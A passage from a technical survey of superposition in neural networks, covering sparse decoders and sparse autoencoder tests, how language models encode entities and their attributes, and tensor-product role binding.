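Vompa's width grows with k and Garg and colleagues' with k², but the results don't conflict because they choose the set at different times. Vompa fixes the set before drawing the directions at random, so the set can't be chosen to take advantage of accidental overlaps. Garg and colleagues fix the directions first, and their guarantee must hold for any set chosen afterward. Which result is more relevant to a language model depends on whether ordinary text ever produces sets whose directions overlap badly. Training would presumably push apart the directions of features that occur together and interfere harmfully.

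Adding a threshold or a ReLU after the linear map doesn't remove the k². These functions never reverse the order of their inputs, so if they separate the inputs with a feature from those without it, some threshold on the linear map's output already does. A ReLU did far better than any linear readout on the pair of on/off features stored in one number, but it failed whenever both features were on. That failure hardly affects an average over rare features, but it breaks a guarantee that must hold for every set.

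### Decoders that use sparsity

A linear decoder scores each item without accounting for which others are present. Compressed sensing, which Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed around 2006, uses the fact that few items are present. Its best-known decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. For suitable directions, including random ones, this exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values, using a width of only about a constant times k log(M/k).

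Subtracting the items already identified helps because they stop interfering with the rest. The 1,000-dimensional sum, in which 126 non-members passed the test, shows roughly how much this helps. With the threshold raised to 1, about half of the members still pass, and the chance that even one non-member does is about 4 percent. Subtracting the vectors of the accepted items from h leaves only about 25 members in it, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.224 to 0.158. A threshold of 0.75 then finds most of the rest, again with little risk of a false positive, and after another subtraction the last few members stand out clearly. The decoder thus usually recovers the whole set from the same vector. Matching pursuit, a standard algorithm, works this way but subtracts one item at a time.

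The vector held enough information to identify the set. Picking one of 10¹³⁵ sets takes about 450 bits, and 1,000 numbers with eight bits each can hold 8,000.

| Decoder | What it must recover | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products with a threshold, random directions | A set fixed in advance, with high probability | k log M |
| One linear map | Every set | k² log M is enough; (k²/log k) log(M/k) is necessary |
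| One linear map and a threshold or ReLU | Every set | The same lower bound |
| Sparse optimization, suitable directions | Every set | k log(M/k) |

A single transformer layer can't run a search like basis pursuit, since each of its neurons applies one linear map and one simple function. Several successive layers could carry out repeated subtraction, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement decoders of this type. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether trained models decode this way.

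### Smaller codes for sets

With unlimited precision, a single number can encode any set. If item n adds 2ⁿ to the total, binary digit n of the total is 1 when item n is present and 0 otherwise. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer et al., 2017) proposed networks that apply one function to each member of a set, add the results and apply a second function to the sum. It used the same kind of argument to prove that any function of sets drawn from a countable list can take this form. For 10,000 items, though, the number needs 10,000 binary digits, and a small relative error can change which items seem to be present.

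The requirements are different when the members are themselves quantities, such as temperatures. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) showed that if the function encoding each member and the function reading the sum must both be continuous, the sum needs at least k dimensions to support every continuous function of k numbers. Even computing the maximum requires this many. This number of dimensions is also enough. For two numbers a and b, one can store a + b and a² + b², which together determine the pair. No single continuous quantity can do this for all pairs. These results set a minimum number of dimensions for sets of arbitrary numbers, but they don't limit lists of discrete entities in the same way, and they ignore noise.

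The best argument for the wider codes is that they tolerate noise better. Vompa considers a memory that lists the index and value of each of the k active features. This takes a width proportional to k, less than any code in the table, but a small error in a stored index can turn one item into a different one. The same error in a sum of nearly orthogonal vectors shifts all the scores slightly. Networks are also much easier to train when small changes in their activations have small effects.

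### From storing to computing

Everything so far concerns features that an earlier layer has already computed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this representational superposition and distinguishes it from computational superposition, in which a layer computes with more features than it has neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) works out how much more width computational superposition requires.

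One task is to permute features, so that input feature 1 might switch on output feature 730, input feature 2 might switch on output feature 12, and so on. If only a few features are active at once, a vector can represent M on/off outputs in about log M dimensions. But a million features have 1,000,000! possible permutations, and the weights need 18.5 million bits to specify one of them. A square matrix with one bit per weight would need a width of 4,300 to store that many bits. The previous section's limit for lists of statements of the form "A and B are both active" comes from the same counting argument. With fixed depth and precision, M outputs of either kind need a width of at least about √(M log M), even if the network is allowed to make errors on some inputs.

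Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the bound, with about √M log M neurons. When each input affects only a few outputs, the design assigns each output a channel, which is a group of neurons it shares with other outputs, and sends the relevant inputs there. The answers are exact, so layers can be stacked without errors building up. The basic design assumes that very few inputs are active at once. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log M. For ten inputs, k2ᵏ is already 10,240, so the design is much less practical than its dependence on M suggests.

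A single fixed task can require a smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes "A and B" for all M(M − 1)/2 pairs of M on/off inputs. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons connected to both. Other pairs sometimes activate these neurons too, but when few inputs are on, their effect largely averages out. If every input has its own axis, the width grows only as log⁸ M. For a million inputs, however, log⁸ M is 25 billion, so we learn about growth rates from this result but little about networks anyone could build.

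Hänni and colleagues also found that a linear map can already read every such pair from suitable random networks. A probe that reads "A and B" is therefore weak evidence that training built a circuit for it.

### Do toy networks compute in superposition?

Training might never find solutions like these. Elhage and colleagues found an early sign that it can when they trained small networks to output the absolute values of sparse features. The obvious solution uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive and one for negative values. As Shi and colleagues recount, the trained networks instead shared neurons between features, and when one neuron activated a wrong output, another suppressed that output. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of pairwise statements in toy networks, points out that the hidden layer in these experiments was also narrower than the input, which makes it hard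 to separate the effects of having few neurons from those of squeezing the inputs together.

A later toy network seemed to give cleaner evidence of computation in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trained a network with a layer of 50 neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 sparse inputs. A shortcut around the layer, like the residual stream of a transformer, supplied the xᵢ term. Each input was represented by a random direction in this 1,000-dimensional stream. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. But the paper already cautioned that the solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

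Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the stream returns each input mixed with a little of the others, and the 50 neurons can lower the loss by correcting this. The neurons have to fit ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. With the mixing removed, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued its training without it. For small amounts of mixing, more mixing lowered the loss, whereas it would be expected to raise the loss if it only interfered with computing the ReLUs. The researchers didn't fully work out the trained solution, but their tests show that the original evidence doesn't establish computation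 in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the shortcut and changed the loss. The network still computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest when trained on the average squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the average fourth power of the error. Splitting one error of 1 into four errors of ½ leaves the sum of the squares unchanged but cuts the sum of the fourth powers to a quarter, so the new loss favours spreading errors out. The simple solution had 28 times the loss of the trained network. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, all gave evenly spread errors too.

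They could also explain much of how this network works. Each input strongly activates its own group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. The output layer identifies an input by its group. For pairs of inputs with groups of equal size, they moved the activations caused by one input onto the other's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second input every time. A reconstruction of the weights from the groups and just three numbers had a loss only 13 percent higher than the original network's. Sharing neurons does make the outputs less accurate. They are systematically too small, which limits the leakage into inactive features.

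Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement is mostly a group correcting its own example. The last result is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition. It doesn't show that language models compute this way, because the toy task has only one layer and language models are trained on a loss that is neither the squared error nor the fourth power of the error.

### When nobody knows the directions

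The decoders above need to know the direction of every item. Researchers studying a trained language model usually have only its activations, and have to estimate the directions and the feature values together. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on the activation vectors of one layer. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Σⱼ zⱼuⱼ + c.

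The entries of z, which researchers call latents, are the estimated feature values, the uⱼ are the estimated directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣⱼ|zⱼ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead fix the number of active latents. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, often 32 times as many. Researchers hope that if a direction helps to reconstruct many activations from few parts, the model itself uses that direction.

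Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They counted a direction as found if a latent's direction overlapped it by more than 0.8. When all the features were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, found 99.9 percent. With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK found 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

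This test is demanding because, by the membership calculation, the noise on each score has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, and about 400 inactive features would pass a threshold of 0.5 even if every direction were known. Yet TopK's success in the first setting shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other designs reconstructed the data fairly well without finding them, so good reconstruction is not evidence that a design has found the right features.

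Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an openly released Google model, and compared them with constrained versions whose directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The constrained version scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90 on how well a short description of a latent predicts the texts that activate it. Another test measures whether swapping latents between, say, Paris and Tokyo changes the country the model names without changing other facts. The constrained version did as well as the ordinary one on this test, and sometimes better.

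A direction that has an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that point, so the constrained autoencoders could learn a good deal. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. With frozen directions, the autoencoder explained 58 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the ordinary version and 79 percent for the constrained one. The editing score also fell, from above 0.7 to about 0.6. However, frozen random directions matched the trained ones on a third test, which looks for the single latent that best predicts a concept such as a person's profession. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. The constrained directions would generally have failed the 0.8 standard used in the artificial test, yet they scored about as well as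 the ordinary ones. High scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features, though it may have found some of them.

The training objective helps to explain why rare features go missing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines when a dictionary (a set of feature directions) is the right one, by analogy with a dictionary of words. If the words are well chosen, any dictionary with one fewer word that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. This favours the true dictionary in principle, but the extra words may be needed in only a few situations. An autoencoder is trained to minimise an average, so dropping a feature that almost never occurs raises that average only slightly, and the freed latent can be used to describe a common feature more finely. Shi and colleagues list this splitting of one model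 feature across several latents among the known failures. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn different features, which would be odd if each were simply finding the model's own.

Standard autoencoders face the same interference as the one-step decoders above, because they compute their latents with one linear map and a ReLU or a similar function. Vompa suggests that this may be why autoencoders have trouble with unusual combinations of features, and that a language model could pack its features more densely than such an autoencoder can read. His alternative starts from the usual estimate and repeatedly corrects it, using the part of h that the estimate doesn't yet explain. The best decoder depended on how the feature values were distributed. For language models, where a few active features are much stronger than the rest, subtracting the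 strongest first worked best.

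## What the vector for a single entity contains

A network could give each entity a direction of its own, unrelated to all the others. It could also build an entity's vector by adding up directions for attributes that many entities share, or it could do both. In that case the vector for entity e would be

s = uₑ + Σₐ vₐ, with a running over the attributes of e,

where uₑ is the entity's own direction and each vₐ is the direction of a shared attribute. Shared attributes alone can go a long way. With 100 of them to choose from, an entity that has five can be any of 75 million combinations. But they can't separate two villages that have all their attributes in common.

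### Hinton's family trees

An early network learned such attributes by itself. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained it on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 facts involving twelve relationships, such as father, wife and aunt. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the output unit for every correct answer. For Colin and aunt, it had to activate two units because Colin has two aunts.

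The input had one unit for each of the 24 people, so it contained no information about which people were alike. These units fed into only six others, which forced the network to represent each person with six numbers. Another six units represented the relationship, and later layers combined the two. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly.

Hinton then looked at the weights leading into the six units. One unit mostly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The facts didn't state any of these attributes. Most of the units ignored nationality, so English people had vectors similar to those of their Italian counterparts, and what the network learned about one tree helped with the other. Hinton held out four facts,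 and the network got all four right after one training run and three after another. Four facts are a tiny test, but a method that associated people with their usual answers would have done badly, because in training the person in each question had appeared only with other answers.

None of the six units encoded sex. According to Hinton, this is because each relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer, which makes the sex of the person in the question redundant. Training on questions separates the vectors of two entities only as far as the questions require, so the network could have given the husband and wife of an oldest-generation couple exactly the same vector. They have the same children, and the only other questions are who his wife is and who her husband is, so no question applies to both of them with different answers.

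### From a name to a vector

A name often consists of several tokens. "Miles" could begin many names, and attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so the last token of "Miles Davis" is the first position where the model can use the whole name. Researchers usually read the entity's vector there. A description that comes after the name can't affect this vector. If the prompt mentions Munich and then explains that this is the film, only the vectors at later tokens can reflect the explanation.

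To identify a person, the network needs a nonlinear step that responds to the first name and the surname together, because adding up the tokens' vectors isn't enough. Suppose Anna Brown and Ben Clark play tennis, while Anna Clark and Ben Brown play golf. If a person's score for tennis were the sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname, the tennis players' scores would have the same total as the golfers', because both pairs use the same four names. No threshold could then have both tennis players above it and both golfers below it.

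According to earlier work summarised in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), MLP layers perform this step and add many of the entity's attributes to the vector, relying mostly on the name and little on the text before it. The process can go wrong for obscure people. Rohweder and colleagues found that a model confused little-known actors with other entities with the same surname.

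### Reading attributes with a linear map

If an entity's vector is a sum that includes its attributes, a single linear map should be able to read the same attribute from many entities. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Let s be the musician's vector at a middle layer and o the final vector, from which the model reads off its answer. Between the two lie many nonlinear layers, which Hernandez and colleagues replaced with

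o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W is the Jacobian, which describes how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight example musicians. The constant vector b is averaged over the same eight, and the factor β corrects for the tendency of such maps to underestimate how much o changes. The map was then tested on other musicians by counting how often its top token matched the model's own, using only facts that the model got right.

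In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the map gave the same answer as the model for more than half the subjects in 48 percent of the relations. For other relations, such as the chief executives of companies, it mostly failed even though the model answered correctly. The map was much less accurate when applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer had added to it. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map in reverse to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis must change for the model to answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

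These results are good evidence for shared attributes. The map works for new musicians, so the vectors of trumpet players must have something in common. If every musician had an unrelated direction, a map fitted to eight musicians would not work for a ninth. But the map discards any part of the vector that doesn't affect the answer, so its success doesn't rule out an additional direction specific to Miles Davis.

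Rohweder and colleagues later investigated why the linear map works for some relations and not for others. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found that the map's answer matched the model's for 87.5 percent of countries when the question was their capital, but for only 7.5 percent of people when the question was their father. They suspected that the difference depends more on what the subject's vector already contains than on the relation. To test this, they computed Jacobians with the neutral prompt "[entity] is known for" and averaged them over entities of the same type. They then applied the averaged Jacobian to each subject's vector and recorded how high the model's answer to the real question ranked. Although this score uses no information about the relation, it predicted quite well how the linear map would do. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation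 was 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order in both.

Both measures rely on Jacobians of the same network, so some of this agreement may come from the method. A check without Jacobians gave weaker support for the same conclusion. Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each entity and recorded whether it mentioned the correct answer. The model mentioned the country for 96 percent of cities but the father for only 11 percent of people. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the neutral readout put the correct answer among its top five tokens. Merullo and colleagues had found in 2025 that the linear map works better when subject and object often appear together in the training text. A model's vector for a person seems to contain what texts usually mention about that person, while rarer facts are either absent or take a more complicated form.

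The success rates call for some caution because they count only the first token of the answer. When asked which university a person attended, Olmo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can do well on this question without identifying any university. The map also did much better on the gender of first names than the neutral readout predicted, presumably because there are only two possible answers. It did worse than predicted on fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers.

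Eight examples may also be too few to find all the linearly readable information. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each relation on 80 percent of the entities and tested it on the rest, in five language models. For people, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct token in the probe's list, was 0.44 at the embedding and 0.69 at the best layer. The value at the embedding is surprisingly high, perhaps because the end of a name often hints at nationality or language. On a separate benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, again restricted to facts the models knew, the probes put the correct token first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

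The evidence from these language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues found stronger evidence in small transformers they trained on random facts. Each entity's learned embedding was close to a sum of attribute vectors, one for each relation, and the researchers prove that such sums are enough for recall.

### Places, dates and familiar names

A numerical attribute needs only one direction, however many values it can take. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the vectors that Meta's Llama 2 models produce for the names of places, historical figures and creative works. In the largest model, the probes recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out places around the world with an R² of about 0.91. They recovered historical figures' years of death somewhat less accurately.

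The probes became less accurate when Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries or regions, so they probably relied partly on information about which country a place is in. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in 2009 that counts of how often the names of large American cities occur near each other in newspapers are enough to estimate roughly where the cities are. The evidence for Llama 2 comes mostly from probes, so it is less clear than for the small city network of Prieto and colleagues how much the model uses the coordinates to answer questions about geography.

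An entity's vector can also indicate whether the model can recall facts about the entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find latents in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and other latents that were active on names it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" latents made the chat version of the model decline more questions, while strengthening the "known" ones made it produce made-up facts about unfamiliar entities. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for declining to answer are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them.

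Familiarity is a very widely shared attribute, so it doesn't distinguish one famous person from another. It is also separate from the recall of any particular fact. A model can recognise a scientist's name, fail to recall the titles of her papers, and generate a false one because the familiar name has suppressed its tendency to decline to answer.

### Entities in Anthropic's dictionaries

The best-known candidate for an entity with its own direction is the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, one latent's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. It was the most active latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. It also responded to pictures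 of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has an elementary direction for the bridge, because a sum of attributes is also a direction, and training can favor giving common sums their own autoencoder latents. Suppose the bridge's vector were the sum of four orthogonal attribute directions, each with value 1. Describing it with four latents would add 4λ to the training loss. The sum has length √4 = 2, so one latent pointing along it would have the value 2 and add only 2λ, with an equally perfect reconstruction. With k attributes, the penalty falls from kλ to √k λ. A dedicated latent therefore reduces the average loss if the combination is common enough. The steering experiment can't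 distinguish an elementary direction from a sum either, since increasing the sum increases all four attributes together.

The latent's neighbours suggest that its direction does include attributes the entity shares with others. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, close to it, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. If each entity had an unrelated direction, the latents would not be arranged like this. How finely the latents divided entities also changed with the size of the dictionary. In this region of the vector space, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

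Templeton and colleagues also tested how many entities have a latent of their own. They gave the model a phrase naming the entity, took the five latents with the highest activation on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each responds to. A human rater then judged whether any description was specific to that entity. In the largest dictionary, this search found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had one, while elements that appear rarely or not at all did not.

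Scaling Monosemanticity measured how a name's frequency affects its chance of having its own latent, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The chance rose along similar S-shaped curves as names became more common. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million working latents in the three dictionaries. A name had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, the name of a village that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents for an even chance.

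This result is about the dictionary, and the model knows more than the dictionary's latents show. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. A borough without its own latent can still have a distinctive vector, which the dictionary describes with several more general latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Some information may also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which accounted for up to 35 percent of their variance. The dictionary also covers only one layer, and a fact about a borough can remain in the weights until the text makes it relevant.

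The experiment can't separate two possible effects of frequency. The autoencoders were trained on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own training data, so an element that is rare for the model is also rare for them. The model may represent a rare element less distinctly, and the autoencoder may have had too few examples to learn it.

### Cells that respond to one person

Neuroscientists have found something that looks more like a local code in people. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2005) describes recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to many different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, including some of her in costume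 as Catwoman, and to her written name. Researchers now call such cells concept cells.

Each of these cells may also respond to people or things the patient was not shown, since a session includes only about a hundred different ones. From recordings of this kind, Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of items. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell then responds to some 50 to 150 of them. Such a cell has a 61 percent chance of responding to none of 100 randomly chosen items and a 30 percent chance of responding to exactly one. More than three quarters of the cells that respond at all would therefore appear to respond to only one item.

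Each cell may respond to fewer items than estimated. Researchers often choose pictures of people and places the patient knows well, which may activate more cells, and they easily miss cells that stay silent throughout a session. Still, the estimate suggests a sparse distributed code rather than one cell per person. The items that share a cell are often related. For example, the Jennifer Aniston cell later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

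The Golden Gate Bridge latent resembles a concept cell in that it responds to names, descriptions and pictures of one thing, and more weakly to related things. But it is a direction across many units, and most latents have no single neuron that responds similarly. When Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers, 82 percent of the latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. This contrast with the brain may be partly due to the methods, because researchers who examine one cell at a time will miss any entity that the brain represents only as a direction across many cells.

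## Binding entities to roles

Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues list other pairs that a plain sum can't distinguish: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P", and, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe". To tell such pairs apart, a network has to bind each filler, such as "cats", to a role, such as subject.

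If a network used an unrelated direction for every combination of entity and role, such as one for cats as subject and another for cats as object, it would have to learn each direction separately, including those for combinations that hardly ever occur in text. Nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. The network would have enough room for all these directions, since 1.6 million entities and 1,000 roles make 1.6 billion combinations, and a width of 4,096 has space for at least ten billion directions with overlaps below 0.15.

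### The systematicity challenge

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as theories of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Native speakers who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", whereas a tourist who has memorised a phrase book may know only one of the two sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of native speakers' understanding systematicity.

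If the mind combines symbols by rules, systematicity is easy to explain, because both sentences use the same symbols and the same rule. A neural network can have both abilities, but it could just as well have only one. So the claim that the mind is a neural network doesn't explain why people who have one ability in their own language also have the other. If somebody built a network whose states had parts that rules could combine, Fodor and Pylyshyn would count it as an implementation of symbols, not an alternative to them.

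Paul Smolensky agreed that representations need parts, but argued that the parts can be vectors added together in one pattern of activity. He presented a method for this, tensor product representations, in 1987 and described it at length in 1990. He also thought that networks follow symbolic rules approximately and approach them in some limit, so symbolic descriptions are necessary but not exact. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a vector aren't really there. They argued that only the sum is a physical state of the network, so only the sum can cause anything.

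### Tensor products step by step

Smolensky's method needs one vector for each filler and one for each role. For example, the fillers could be cats = [1, 2] and dogs = [2, 1], and the roles could be subject = [1, 0] and object = [1, 1]. The verb would need a third role and a third dimension, so this example leaves it out.

Binding multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. The result is a matrix, the outer product f ⊗ r, with a row for each filler entry and a column for each role entry. The sum of the matrices for all the bound pairs represents the sentence.

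| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have matrices that differ only in the second column. The first columns are both [3, 3], the sum of the vectors for cats and dogs, because both role vectors begin with 1.

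To find out who is the subject, one multiplies the matrix by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here this is [1, −1]. Taking its dot product with each row of the matrix for "cats chase dogs" gives 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is the vector for cats. The matrix for "dogs chase cats" gives [2, 1], which is dogs. The unbinding vector for the object is [0, 1], and it picks out the second column. In general, if T is the sum of all the bound pairs and uⱼ is the unbinding vector for role j, then

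T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ and Tuⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ·uⱼ) = fⱼ.

Every term with a different role disappears because its role vector has a dot product of zero with the unbinding vector. Reading with the role vector [1, 0] instead would have returned [3, 3], a mixture of both animals. The unbinding vector differs from the role vector for the same reason that a good probe can differ from the direction of the feature it reads.

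Each matrix f ⊗ r can be flattened into a vector, so a tensor product representation is still a sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. The directions for cats as subject and cats as object are both built from the same vector for cats, so a network needs about 1.6 million vectors for its entities and roles instead of 1.6 billion for their combinations. It can also represent an entity in a role where that entity has not appeared before.

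### Nested structures and fixed-width codes

The matrix has as many entries as the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector. Exact unbinding of every role requires role vectors with at least one dimension per role, so ten roles in a width of 4,096 leave about 400 dimensions for each filler. A very long list of entities can still share those 400 dimensions, because exact unbinding returns one filler at a time, without interference from the others.

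Nested structures need much larger representations. In "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs", what Ann thinks is itself represented by a matrix, and binding it to a role multiplies each of its entries by each entry of the role vector. With fillers of length 100 and roles of length 10, every level of nesting makes the representation ten times larger, and five levels need ten million numbers. Gary Marcus raised this objection in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and calculated a figure of the same order of magnitude for five levels, as Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) recount in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*.

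Other binding methods keep the width fixed. The best known is circular convolution, which Tony Plate proposed in 1991 for what he called holographic reduced representations. It computes

(f ⊛ r)ⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢr₍ⱼ₋ᵢ₎,

where the index of r wraps around at the ends. This amounts to adding up the outer product along its diagonals, so that two vectors of length d give another vector of length d. In the example, "cats chase dogs" becomes [4, 5] and "dogs chase cats" becomes [5, 4]. These are still different, and they take two numbers instead of four. But "cats chase cats" also gives [4, 5], so information has been lost.

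With hundreds of random entries per vector, complete collisions like this are very unlikely, and the loss appears as noise instead. Unbinding returns the right filler plus an error that grows with the number of bound pairs, much like the noise in a plain sum. The decoder must then compare the result with a list of known fillers and choose the closest. Plate's method belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures. Another member, Multiply-Add-Permute, binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. If every entry is +1 or −1, multiplying by the role a second time restores the filler exactly, and the noise comes only from the other pairs in the sum.

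Approximate unbinding can still recover a filler exactly, because a decoder that chooses the closest known filler finds the right one whenever the noise is small enough. Chuma and colleagues, who are promoting their own architecture, therefore seem to overstate the problem when they call any approximate unbinding fatal. They think that a representation that one can't take apart exactly is a mixture without real parts. Their method shifts the bits of the filler and combines them with those of the role by "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Both steps have exact inverses, but capacity is still limited, since L bits have only 2ᴸ states whichever operation sets them. Chuma and colleagues themselves report that their memory fails when stored blocks collide.

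### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Nobody builds tensor products into ordinary language models, but training might produce something equivalent. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula

h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to the vectors of trained networks, a method they call DISCOVER. The matrix W takes the entries of the summed outer products and converts them into a vector of the network's own width. The researchers first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the squared difference between the formula's output and the network's vector h. Finally, they replace h with the formula's output on new inputs and run the rest of the network. The approximation counts as correct only if the network's entire output is right.

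The simplest example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One part compresses the list into 64 numbers, and another part uses them to write the reversed list. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the formula could replace the network's vector with at least 99.98 percent accuracy in all ten trained copies. Counting only from the end worked almost as well, but counting only from the start did poorly, which makes sense for a network that outputs the last letter first. Giving all letters the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum, failed. Across four network designs and three tasks that depend on order, average accuracy with positions counted from both ends never fell below 97 percent. The plain sum worked fairly well for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, so the networks seem to rely on order mainly when the task requires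 it.

For large language models, the researchers studied the vector at the period that ends a list or sentence, because this is the first position where the model can have the whole sentence available. They tested seven openly released models, from GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma-3-27b. A language model has no separate part that turns this vector back into a sentence, so they trained a small transformer to do it. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this decoder recovered every word from both the models' own vectors and the formula's vectors.

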